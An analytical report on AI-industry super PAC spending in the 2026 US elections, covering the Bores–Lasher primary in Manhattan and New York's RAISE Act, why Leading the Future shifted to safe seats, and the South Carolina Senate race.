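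Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman and former Palantir data scientist, entered the race in October 2025. He had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. His main rivals were Micah Lasher, an assemblyman who had once worked for Nadler; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy; and George Conway, a lawyer known for attacking Trump.

### What the RAISE Act requires

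The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act requires the largest developers of advanced AI models to write safety plans for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). These developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

Bores wrote the original bill with state senator Andrew Gounardes, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul replaced the text with wording taken almost entirely from California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*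 (2026).

The sponsors then won back some of what Hochul had removed. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the bargaining, and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) gives the revenue threshold.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those above a threshold for computing costs | Those above a revenue threshold | Those with more than $500 million in revenue |
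| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What triggers a report | An incident, or a belief that one is imminent | A confirmed incident | An incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Unsafe models | Companies may not release them | No ban | No ban, but safety plans must include a warning |

Losing the ban mattered most, because the ban would have limited what companies could release, not only what they had to disclose. The revenue threshold also exempts developers that have raised billions from investors but sell little. In return, the sponsors got a new state office to oversee AI. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, and the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no company had to comply with it before Manhattan voted.

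### Why Leading the Future still opposed its author

Leading the Future chose Bores as a target while the bill was still on Hochul's desk. Bores (2026) recalled in The Nation that he heard the news on November 16 and learned three weeks later that the group would spend at least $10 million. Its first advertisements ran in the second week of December.

Leading the Future later accepted the weakened law but continued to call its sponsor's views extreme, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*. The group did not tell them why it accepted the law. Tech:NYC (2025), a technology trade group, welcomed the final version because matching California's rules reduced the patchwork of state laws. Leading the Future had complained about that patchwork when it criticized the original bill, so it may have accepted the final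 version for the same reason.

The network's opposition to Bores makes more sense as an attempt to stop future AI laws. Bores described California's statute as "merely a first step". He wanted Congress to tax companies' use of AI, protect children and require transparency about safety testing, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*. Defeating him would also serve the network's aim of deterring other legislators.

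Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future argued in June that Anthropic, its investors and groups it funded were spending millions to put Bores in Congress. But Public First's Democratic arm entered the race only in February, two months after the attacks began.

### How the spending grew

By February 19, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, had spent $1.1 million against Bores. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that day that Public First's arm was spending its first $450,000 on the race. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* gives figures for March, and Brown and colleagues and NOTUS cover the last week before the vote. The final figures come from FEC data in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

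| Date in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $602,208 |
| June 17 | $7.6 million | More than $10 million |
| Eve of the vote | About $8 million | About $12 million, from Public First alone |
| After the vote | $8.15 million | $19.26 million |

Bores's supporters had spent far less than his opponents by March but ended up spending more than twice as much. Leading the Future also spent most of its money late. AI Directory's *AI super PAC spending boosts Alex Bores* cites a May estimate that the group had spent only $2.4 million, so about 70 percent of the attack money came in the final weeks.

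Published totals for the race range from about $19 million to $27.4 million. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* reports around $11 million from Public First and $8 million from Leading the Future, for a total of about $19 million. A count of the same two networks a few days later would reach about $21 million, and PaidForPolitics' figures for the whole cycle put their total at $23.2 million. The highest totals also include other committees that supported Bores. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) uses a Politico tally of about $18 million for Bores, which includes Chris Larsen's super PAC.

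Three sources roughly account for the $19.26 million. Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.0 million and Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000. Larsen had pledged $3.5 million, and if his super PAC spent all of it, the total is about $18.8 million. Anthropic's gift came with a condition, and Larsen, though an Anthropic investor, used his own money, so it is misleading to describe the whole sum as Anthropic's, as news reports often do.

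These totals exclude the $10 million in non-AI money that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent supporting Lasher. Bloomberg's group and Leading the Future together spent about $18 million to help Lasher or hurt Bores, almost as much as the AI groups spent supporting Bores.

### What the advertisements were about

The December attacks did mention AI and criticised the RAISE Act by name. Other attacks concerned Bores's years at Palantir, which has worked on immigration enforcement for the federal government. Bores says he left the company in 2019 because of this work.

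*Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the attacks avoided AI safety because the group's position on it was so unpopular. This claim is wrong about the first advertisements but fits the ones about Palantir. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a Politico Magazine article, reports that Bores had predicted something similar. The Palantir attack was an odd choice for a network whose donors include Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir.

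Bores's own advertisements made AI regulation a central theme. The Verge reported that the campaign had not planned this and that the rival super PACs had pushed the AI label onto the candidate. The timing supports this account, because the campaign bought its first New York advertising on May 11, after five months in which viewers had seen Bores mainly in advertisements paid for by others.

Public First's help also gave Bores's opponents a line of attack, because he was running against AI money while a lot of it was being spent to support him. In a June debate, Schlossberg accused Bores of being "in the pocket of big tech", and Lasher said he was the better choice on AI because no big AI company was backing him.

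### The result

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9 percent |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9 percent |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9 percent |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2 percent |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1 percent |

Lasher won by 4,303 votes. The AI groups spent about $254 for every ballot cast, and Bores's supporters spent more than $500 for each vote he received.

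In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. He then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A week before the vote, Brad Carson of Public First had said, "We win either way," and called Lasher "very good on AI issues too."

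That was true of the policy, but Carson's network had spent $15 million on the candidate who lost. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that the safeguards groups had wanted to say they had elected a champion of AI regulation. Leading the Future kept that candidate out of Congress, but the winner also supported the RAISE Act.

### Did the attacks work?

NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. The attacks could have decided the race. Bores would have won if about 2,200 of Lasher's voters had switched to him, and $8 million buys a lot of advertising in a primary with 108,000 voters.

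The polls do not show Bores losing ground as the attacks grew, however. Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* found Lasher at 22 percent and Bores at 20 in mid-May, with 32 percent undecided. Leading the Future spent most of its money after that poll. Both candidates gained support by election day, when Bores received about nine votes for every ten of Lasher's, nearly the same ratio as in the poll. The poll's margin of error was 4.8 points, so it could have missed a modest shift. Bores's supporters were also spending heavily in those weeks, and their advertising may have offset the attacks.

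Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. When Axios asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, took this as a sign that Leading the Future knew it had not caused the defeat. The group could equally have been reluctant to boast about a win that attracted so much bad publicity.

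### Did they backfire?

Calvin argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who he said was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Bores also told reporters in March that the attacks were good for name recognition, according to West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* (2026). Nguyen, a reporter at The Verge, suggested in May that Bores might be the real winner of the fight between the AI companies.

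Calvin's starting point is hard to check because the published polls begin in February, two months after the first attacks. One from early February did put Bores at 9 percent. The later polls disagree, and candidates or super PACs paid for several of them. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) reports a survey for Conway's campaign, and the two AI networks gave their own polls to Transformer. Hart Research, a Democratic firm, polled the district in March and May.

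| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, late February | 11 | 6 | 23 | 36 |
| Public First, late February | 20 | 19 | 18 | 30 |
| GQR for Conway, February 25 to March 2 | 11 | 11 | 25 | 33 |
| Hart Research, March 9 to 13 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 31 |
| Hart Research, May 6 to 9 | 21 | 20 | 17 | 28 |
| Emerson College, May 16 and 17 | 20 | 22 | 11 | 32 |

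Public First's poll put Bores nine points higher than Leading the Future's did, though the two were taken within days of each other. Emerson's May poll gave him almost double his share in Leading the Future's February poll, but the same share as in Public First's.

Comparing polls by the same firm avoids some of this problem. Between Hart's two polls, Bores gained two points and Lasher six. GQR's mid-May poll showed Bores up 15 points and Lasher up 12 from its previous poll, but it did not report undecided voters separately this time, which inflates both gains. Lasher had no AI money behind him and no prominent adversary, yet he rose about as fast as Bores. Much of Bores's rise therefore probably came from voters making up their minds and leaving Schlossberg, which would have happened without the attacks.

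There is stronger evidence that the attacks backfired by bringing Bores money than by winning him votes. Larsen told Brown and colleagues that his decision to get involved "resulted directly" from threats, which he attributed to OpenAI, to make examples of candidates. Public First's founders also created their network to counter Leading the Future. Without the attacks, Bores would probably have had far less than $19 million of outside support and much less national press. But if that support kept Bores close to Lasher, the attacks helped him only because they provoked more than twice as much spending in response, which few other candidates could count on.

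### Did local politics decide it?

Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*, and Hochul and Bloomberg also backed him. Prediction markets had him well ahead in March, when most polls did not. He comfortably won the Upper West Side, Nadler's old base, and did better than expected on the Upper East Side, which Bores represented in the Assembly.

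Lasher also led Bores by 32 percent to 21 percent among likely voters aged 50 and over in a June poll by Siena College for AARP, which represents older Americans.

Endorsements cannot explain everything, since Bores also had important local supporters, including the city's teachers' union, the state AFL-CIO and Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the Upper East Side in Congress for decades. Lasher also polled at only 6 percent in Leading the Future's survey two weeks after Nadler endorsed him, although Public First's poll that month put him at 19 percent.

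AI may have mattered less to voters than to donors. Rogelberg cites research by the Democratic firm Blue Rose in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, though it was rising in importance faster than any other. Both leading candidates had supported the RAISE Act, so voters who cared about AI safety had little reason to choose between them on that issue. Before the vote, Carson warned NOTUS against reading too much into the result.

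Lasher's local support and Bloomberg's $10 million are enough to explain a four-point win, but AI-funded ads for and against Bores could each have moved thousands of votes and largely canceled out. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that it was hard to see another battle like this one coming, and no later race in 2026 drew as much AI money.

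## Whether public anger made the groups change tactics

The two networks spent far less after the New York race. In an October 29 analysis for The Intercept, Sledge argued that public anger explained the change. By then, the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and only $8.5 million on the general election. Leading the Future, the larger spender, had spent its general election money mostly on safe seats. Only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which could decide control of Congress.

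The observers Sledge interviewed thought the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool, a research director at Public Citizen, said AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". But these observers were judging the super PACs from outside, and Leading the Future did not reply to The Intercept.

### How The Intercept arrived at 5 percent

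Sledge combined FEC records with independent race ratings. Raters usually place each race on a scale from safe for one party to toss-up, so the number of contested races depends on which ratings count as contested. For Leading the Future, Sledge used ratings from FiftyPlusOne, an election analytics site. Bot Mutiny reports that, by those ratings, 31 percent of the $7.4 million the network had spent on the general election by October 26 went to competitive races. The 5 percent figure is broader, covering spending by both Leading the Future and Public First over the whole cycle, including primaries.

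The published figures allow a rough check. The calculation below is a reconstruction, not Sledge's own.

| Spending by October 26 | Amount | Share of the networks' $59.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, contested general election races (31 percent of $7.4 million) | $2.3 million | 3.9 percent |
| The same, plus all of Public First's general election spending | $3.4 million | 5.7 percent |
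| Both networks, all general election races | $8.5 million | 14.4 percent |

The true share should be between 3.9 and 5.7 percent, depending on how much of Public First's $1.1 million went to contested races, so the 5 percent figure is about right.

The 5 percent share is low partly because the networks had already spent so much on primaries. Even if they had spent every general election dollar in contested races, the share would have been only 14 percent. Sledge also found that most of the primary money went to contests whose outcome was in doubt. The 31 percent figure is the better measure of caution in the autumn because it compares contested races with safe ones in the same election.

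That figure also depends on which committees are counted as part of the network. Sledge found that the only contested race Leading the Future spent on was that of Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. The count appears to leave out the $2.5 million that Building the Future spent on the same candidate. Adding that money raises the contested share from 31 percent to about 48 percent. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wired report that the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. But $4.8 million of that went to Graham, so safe seats received at most a little over half. Still, the network stayed out of nearly every other contested race.

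The ratings also have limits. *PAC Spending Reveals* (Dayen, 2026) reported in September that Republican groups were spending in seats their party should have won almost automatically, evidently because they worried about losing some of them.

Direct spending also excludes gifts to other groups. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in mid-October Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California Democrat and longtime advocate of AI safety laws. That gift was almost three times the $1.1 million Sledge counted for Public First.

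### How far the spending fell

According to Sledge's figures, direct spending by the two networks fell 83 percent between the primaries and the general election. Half of that drop came from one New York race, where the networks had spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. Excluding that race, spending still fell about 70 percent, from $29.4 million to $8.5 million.

Spending fell more steeply at Public First. Its super PACs spent $26.8 million over the whole cycle, and by Sledge's count only about 4 percent of that went to the general election. The figure for Leading the Future was at least 20 percent. If voters' anger at AI were the main reason for spending less, Public First should have had less reason to cut back, because it was asking for stricter rules. A simpler explanation is that its super PACs had already spent nearly everything they had received. Leading the Future still had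 plenty of money, so its restraint is harder to explain.

Leading the Future spent the least in the summer. Citation Needed's tracker put its spending at $24.7 million in early July, and Hashim and Irwin put it at $28.4 million on October 16, estimating that about $4.65 million of that came in the most recent month. By these counts, which do not match exactly, the network spent almost nothing in July and August. Its three older super PACs had reported $36.0 million in spending by November 11, so it spent more in the last few weeks of the campaign than in the three months before them.

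This is consistent with Leading the Future pausing after the New York primary and returning with a more cautious plan. It does not fit well with the late-October claim by Public First spokesman Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez that "Leading the Future is going dark".

The clearest change was that the network stopped attacking candidates. All of its spending against candidates had targeted Bores, who lost in June. It had other possible targets, such as Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for Senate in Michigan, who called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI, a much more drastic measure than anything in Bores's law. The network had the money to attack El-Sayed but did not, which suggests that it no longer wanted to make examples of its opponents.

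Hashim and Irwin found that it even spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, who wanted new restrictions and co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

### How angry the public was

Independent polls by Gallup, Heatmap News and NBC News each found a majority against AI or its data centres. Sledge said in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that opinion had changed startlingly over the previous year, when the super PACs were founded and grew.

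Those results combine voters of all parties, but other signs suggest that the discontent crossed party lines. In June, Michigan Public described a bipartisan consensus that Congress needed to set more rules for AI. On November 3, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. The places voting on data centre bans included Alhambra in California and Emporia in Kansas, states with very different politics.

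The ballot measures probably overstate national feeling, because campaigners put such questions on the ballot where opposition is already strong. Data centres also raise local complaints about electricity bills and land, so someone can vote against one nearby without caring who paid for a candidate's advertising.

TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates* reported on September 1 that President Trump had said communities rejecting data centres would end up "backwards and poor". A Republican candidate who accepted the industry's help could please the president while annoying local voters.

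None of these polls covered campaign money, but Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio how they would react to learning that an AI super PAC had supported a candidate. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support that candidate.

Guardrails Alliance, which wants to make AI money a political liability, commissioned the poll. The sample is large enough to keep sampling error small, but respondents were told a fact that most voters never learn, because the advertisements come from committees with names like American Mission and often don't mention AI. A loyal Republican can also answer "less likely" and still vote for the Republican. The poll has no comparison with other industries, so it can't show whether an oil or banking super PAC would have scored any better.

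The poll is therefore weak evidence that AI money loses votes. It is better evidence of what could happen if a rival campaign told voters where the money came from. Strategists had reason to worry about that even if the three-quarters figure was unrealistic. The Intercept also reported that general election candidates were trying to present themselves as the stronger supporter of AI safety, which makes an AI company's help awkward.

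### What insiders said in October

In a Politico interview in early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the AI industry's political spending and said it was clearly not working. The Russian translation site ИноСМИ carried the interview as *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026). Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated the remark as an admission of failure.

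Altman's remark was unusual because OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors, though OpenAI had been distancing itself from the group since June and criticising the spending helped it do so. The remark was also about the industry as a whole, and the safeguards side had just lost the most expensive race of the cycle. Altman was judging whether the money worked, a month before the vote, and his judgement does not explain why Leading the Future chose safe seats.

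Greg Brockman's decision not to donate more for now became public in the same week, although it was months old. Leading the Future had expected a second $25 million from the Brockmans in the first quarter of 2026, but it never came. In June, ten days after OpenAI published its statement on outside political groups, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". In the message, which Stan quotes, he also apologised that the super PAC had become a distraction for people at the company.

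That puts the message about two weeks before Bores lost, so the defeat cannot have caused the withdrawal. The pressure came from inside the company. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes this pressure using internal messages, and the Wall Street Journal reported that employees saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Staff and voters may have been angry about the same things, but an executive who gives way to employees is trying to keep them, and would have that reason to stop giving even if voters had never heard of Leading the Future.

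Brockman also became more publicly supportive of safeguards. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑* reports that he joined other technology executives in signing a White House accord on AI safety, promising to accept independent audits and to prevent AI systems from getting into places they should not. Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, criticizes the accord as completely voluntary and reliant on internal controls, with no role for government or the public. Because an executive can sign such an agreement and still oppose binding law, signing it is clearer evidence of a concern for appearances than of a change of policy.

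Other donors were unhappy too. Jay Carney, who works for the Democratic investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted ever giving to the operation. Conway's disclosed gift was only $500,000, but losing a prominent Democrat made it harder for the network to present itself as bipartisan. Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) quotes an anonymous Democratic fundraiser from Silicon Valley as saying of the group, "They're trying to hide right now."

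Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesman for the rival group Public First, told The Intercept that Leading the Future's "biggest backers are walking away". That was partly true. The Brockmans had stopped giving after $25 million, and Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September. But its two largest donors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had given $50 million between them, and neither had publicly withdrawn support. Rivera-Rodriguez also had an obvious interest in telling other donors and candidates that the group was finished.

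Leading the Future has not explained the change, and it declined to comment to the New York Times about Brockman. Its last clear statement of strategy came in July, when spokesman Jesse Hunt told Axios that its resources would let it "continue building a deep bench" of allies. Axios expected at the time that the biggest spending was still to come. Supporting reliable candidates in safe seats is one way to build a bench, so the autumn spending matched Hunt's description, though it was less than Axios had expected.

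### Other reasons to choose safe seats

It costs little to win the goodwill of a candidate in a safe seat. The $200,000 spent on Moran would have been hard to notice among the advertising in a close Senate race, but a member with an easy election may well remember it. Sledge suggested that the aim might be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a handful of members can be enough to block a bill. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the crypto industry's super PACs as spreading small sums across such races to reward loyalty and raise their win rates. An AI group would have had these same reasons to back safe candidates even if voters had liked AI.

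In a contested November race, where most voters choose between a Republican and a Democrat, party control also matters more than any single industry's concerns. AI groups accounted for less than 1 percent of outside spending in the general election. A group with limited money gets more influence per dollar in primaries.

Contested races are especially risky for a network that wants support from both parties. Helping a Republican win a seat that decides control of the House antagonizes Democrats who hoped to be in the majority. Leading the Future had already upset the White House by supporting Democrats. Hashim and Irwin argue that it had also repeated the crypto industry's earlier mistake of recruiting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan choices. Staying out of close races would limit further damage to its relations with both parties.

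The same considerations applied to Fairshake and the other crypto super PACs, which wanted allies in both parties, supported many safe candidates and had the same election calendar. Yet White's figures show that they spent about $72 million of their $170 million total, more than 40 percent, on four competitive general election races. They favoured the Republican in all four. The advantages of safe seats did not keep the crypto groups out of close contests, so they are unlikely to fully explain the AI groups' choices.

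The comparison is imperfect, partly because the crypto groups had far more money. Their most expensive race was in Ohio, where they wanted to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Leading the Future had no general election target with Brown's record in Congress. Most voters also paid little attention to crypto, an advantage AI lacked. Bradley Tusk, a political strategist who helped Uber and the betting company FanDuel win over regulators, said in July that AI was too unpopular for the usual method of getting customers to pressure politicians, according to Semafor's *Silicon Valley’s go-to fixer on AI’s unfixable problem* (2026).

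A day before the New York vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that crypto's methods would not work for AI, partly because Bores had gained support while under attack. The polls do not show that the attacks caused his rise, but a strategist who believed they had would have avoided repeating them.

Safeguards groups also behaved differently in the autumn. Tomorrow Together made AI the main subject of its advertising in four competitive House districts, most of which its opponents avoided. It evidently believed that criticising the industry would win votes in close races. However, Tomorrow Together supports only Democrats, so it did not need to worry about offending one party by helping the other.

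### The money left over

Leading the Future had enough money to spend more on the general election than it did. Bot Mutiny cites Sledge's figure of $34 million in hand across the network, based on the network's most recent reports, while Hashim and Irwin report over $20 million in mid-October. The lower figure may cover only the parent committee, which had received about $75.8 million and paid out about $52 million, leaving roughly $24 million. Stan reports that the network ended the cycle with just over $20 million. By any of these counts, it kept at least twice as much as it spent on the general election.

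A reserve may keep deterring legislators from sponsoring AI bills when the new Congress meets. Hashim and Irwin expected the group to reorganize and return with a more partisan plan for 2028. With no new donations arriving, a cautious manager might have saved the remaining money even without public anger.

The network may have saved its money for later because voter anger had made 2026 a bad year to spend it. Dayen argues more generally that the industry's biggest donors were holding back because their help might hurt candidates. Meta's decision to take back $25 million from its state committees in the summer fits this explanation, although the company may have had other reasons.

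Some of the effort had also moved to a campaign in favour of data centres. Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, said it had about $50 million for the campaign, roughly five times what the network spent on the general election. If it did have that much, the industry was responding to public anger by trying to change public opinion directly.

Executives could also seek influence through the White House. Dayen cites Public Citizen's calculation that attendees of the meeting on the safety accord, their families and their companies had spent $227 million on Trump's campaign, super PAC, inauguration and favoured projects, and on legal settlements. The payments began before this election and served many purposes besides AI policy. But a company with access to the president may see less need to fight for a House seat.

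Public anger probably influenced how Leading the Future spent its money more than how much it spent. It is the most convincing explanation for why the group ended the attacks and entered so few close races despite having tens of millions of dollars in the bank. The end of the New York contest, the ordinary advantages of primaries and Public First's lack of cash better explain the fall in total spending.

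### What would settle the question

The network's budgets from early 2026 would be the best evidence. If the network had already set aside about $10 million for the general election, mostly for safe seats, its autumn spending followed a plan made before much of the backlash. If the budgets included close races that the network later dropped, the dates of those decisions would show whether they came after new polling, the New York result or the loss of Brockman's money. Vendors' invoices could also help, since a network worried about voters would have paid for polls on its own reputation.

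Candidates could also say publicly whether they wanted a super PAC's help. If those in close races asked it to stay away and those in safe seats did not, fear of voters would be the more likely explanation.

A better poll could test whether an AI super PAC's support loses a candidate votes. Researchers could show three randomly chosen groups of voters the same two candidates, telling one group that an AI super PAC supported the Republican, another that a banking super PAC did, and the third nothing about money. Comparing how the groups voted would separate dislike of AI money from dislike of industry money in general. It would also measure votes instead of how reluctant people say they are to vote for a candidate with such backing.

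The next filings will show what happens to the reserve. Refunds would suggest that the donors had given up on the project, while heavy spending on the 2028 primaries would suggest that the network had been waiting for elections that fewer people were watching.

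## Which party gained, and the South Carolina Senate race

Overall, AI money did not clearly favour either party. Leading the Future spent nearly twice as much supporting Republicans as supporting Democrats, while Public First spent nearly three times as much supporting Democrats as supporting Republicans. Much of Public First's imbalance came from the New York primary, and much of Leading the Future's came from the South Carolina Senate race, where the Republican Darline Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews.

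### How each network divided its money

Citation Needed's *Networks* gives both networks' spending by party as of early July 2026, when most states had held their primaries. Subtracting those figures from the ones on Citation Needed's later pages gives the spending since then.

| Network and period | For Democrats | For Republicans | Against Democrats | Against Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
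| Leading the Future, to early July | $7.2 million | $9.3 million | $8.0 million | None |
| Leading the Future, early July to November 22 | $3.1 million | $9.5 million | $0.2 million | None |
| Public First, to early July | $15.6 million | $4.7 million | None | $0.1 million |
| Public First, early July to October 22 | None | $1.8 million | None | $0.7 million |

Most of the money spent before July went to primaries, so it did little to help either party win seats. Citation Needed's *Spending by AI PACs* also points out that spending against a Democrat does not always help a Republican. For example, the two networks spent $23.2 million for and against Alex Bores, and another Democrat won the nomination for the safe Democratic seat, so neither party gained.

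About half of the $14.1 million that Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, reportedly spent on Democrats paid for the attacks on Bores. Futurism missed this when it used Los Angeles Times figures to argue that AI companies were "cynically playing both sides".

Excluding spending on the Bores race, both networks leaned Republican. Republicans received 56 percent of Leading the Future's spending in support of candidates up to early July. Public First's Democratic arm spent $18.9 million over the whole cycle, according to PaidForPolitics, whose count of the Bores race is more complete than Citation Needed's. Of that, $15.0 million was for Bores, leaving $3.9 million, less than the roughly $6.5 million Public First spent supporting Republicans.

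Public First spent too little on the general election to give a reliable split between the parties. The difference between the October and November counts, adjusted for their different totals for Bores, suggests that its Democratic arm spent about $1.1 million in the last weeks and its Republican arm about $0.5 million. But Citation Needed also classes as general election money $959,904 that Public First had spent by October 22 supporting Rhett Marques, a Republican running for the House in Alabama. Including that money would turn a small lean towards Democrats into a small lean towards Republicans.

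### How Darline Graham came to hold the seat

Senator Lindsey Graham died of a heart condition on July 11, 2026, in the last months of his six-year term. Trump wanted the senator's sister Darline, a political newcomer, as the interim replacement, and Governor Henry McMaster appointed her, according to WNYC's *Sen. Darline Graham wins GOP nomination for U.S. Senate in South Carolina*. Within days she announced she would also run for the next full term, with Trump's endorsement.

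South Carolina Republicans held a special primary in August to choose a new nominee. No one won it outright, and Graham beat Representative Ralph Norman in a runoff on August 25. Outside groups spent at least $4.9 million against Norman and at least $5 million for Graham, according to News From The States.

American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, paid for at most about a quarter of Graham's outside support in the contest for the nomination. Citation Needed at one point put the group's support for her at $1,194,965, but that figure covered both the runoff and the start of the general election campaign.

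### Why the race became close

Graham began the general election campaign as the heavy favourite. Democrats had not won a Senate election in South Carolina since 1998 (Axios, *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff*, 2026), and Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. In mid-September most observers still considered the seat reliably Republican, but some polls had given Democrats hope (Wu, *Democratic group launches campaign to boost Graham challenger*, 2026).

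*Top Republican super PAC pledges $5 million for South Carolina Senate race* (Bowman and Shabad, 2026) reports that the campaign of Andrews, a pediatrician, spent $6.1 million on advertisements between the beginning of September and early October. Outside Republican groups spent $687,000 in the same weeks, and Graham's campaign spent almost nothing. On October 6, the Senate Leadership Fund, the main Republican super PAC for Senate races, pledged to spend $5 million.

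The national mood was also moving towards Democrats. Senate races in North Carolina and Georgia that had looked close were leaning Democratic, and the race in heavily Republican Kansas had tightened. *Political Enemies Unite to Dunk on MAGA Nepo Senator* (von Lehe, 2026) reports that Jim Hodges and David Beasley, two former South Carolina governors who had once run against each other, endorsed Andrews together. A New York Times/Siena poll published on October 28 had the candidates tied at 48 percent.

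### What Graham said about AI

Graham's known views on AI are almost entirely about data centres. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers," as Rouhandeh reported. By then, many other Republicans were avoiding the subject.

The sources on the race record no position from Graham on preemption, safety testing or liability, the issues that divide the two networks. Newsweek scored the rest of Congress on AI policy in September but gave her no score because she had been a senator for only two months. Her brother voted in 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, but so did nearly every other senator, so his vote is weak evidence of his views or hers.

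### "Data Center Darline"

By late September Andrews was attacking Graham over both her support for data centers and the AI industry's spending on her. The campaign website *Data Center Darline* (2026) quoted Graham as saying, "I just said I'm for data centers." According to the site, a pro-AI super PAC had spent over $1.1 million on her, and the people behind it were Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Andrews could name them because American Mission gets nearly all its money from Leading the Future, which discloses its donors.

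The site tied this to a lawsuit by Spartanburg residents, who argued that the authorities had denied them a meaningful public review of a data centre project worth nearly $3 billion. The site also warned of higher electricity and water bills.

The site misleadingly claimed that Graham, in one of her first acts as a senator, had supported a bill giving data centres nearly $70 billion in tax breaks. One of the articles it linked to as evidence concerns Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill", which became law in July 2025, a year before Graham took office. She did not vote for that law, though she may have supported a later measure.

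Other Democratic groups took up the nickname. Government That Works PAC ran an advertisement claiming that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". This was also an exaggeration, because the money came mostly from investors and executives, and a super PAC cannot legally fund a candidate's campaign. Viewers would still have understood correctly that people who wanted more data centres were paying for advertisements supporting Graham.

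### The result

Andrews won 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). That is a swing of about 22 points from Trump's margin two years earlier.

Opposition to data centres probably helped Andrews, but no one has measured by how much. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits it with shaping several important races in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. Andrews treated data centres as one issue among several, listing them in a statement to Newsweek after lower costs and an end to the war, and before health care. The Democrats' main Senate super PAC bought $750,000 of late digital advertising and planned to use it to attack Graham over rising costs, according to Political Wire's *Senate Democrats’ Super PAC Spends in South Carolina* (2026).

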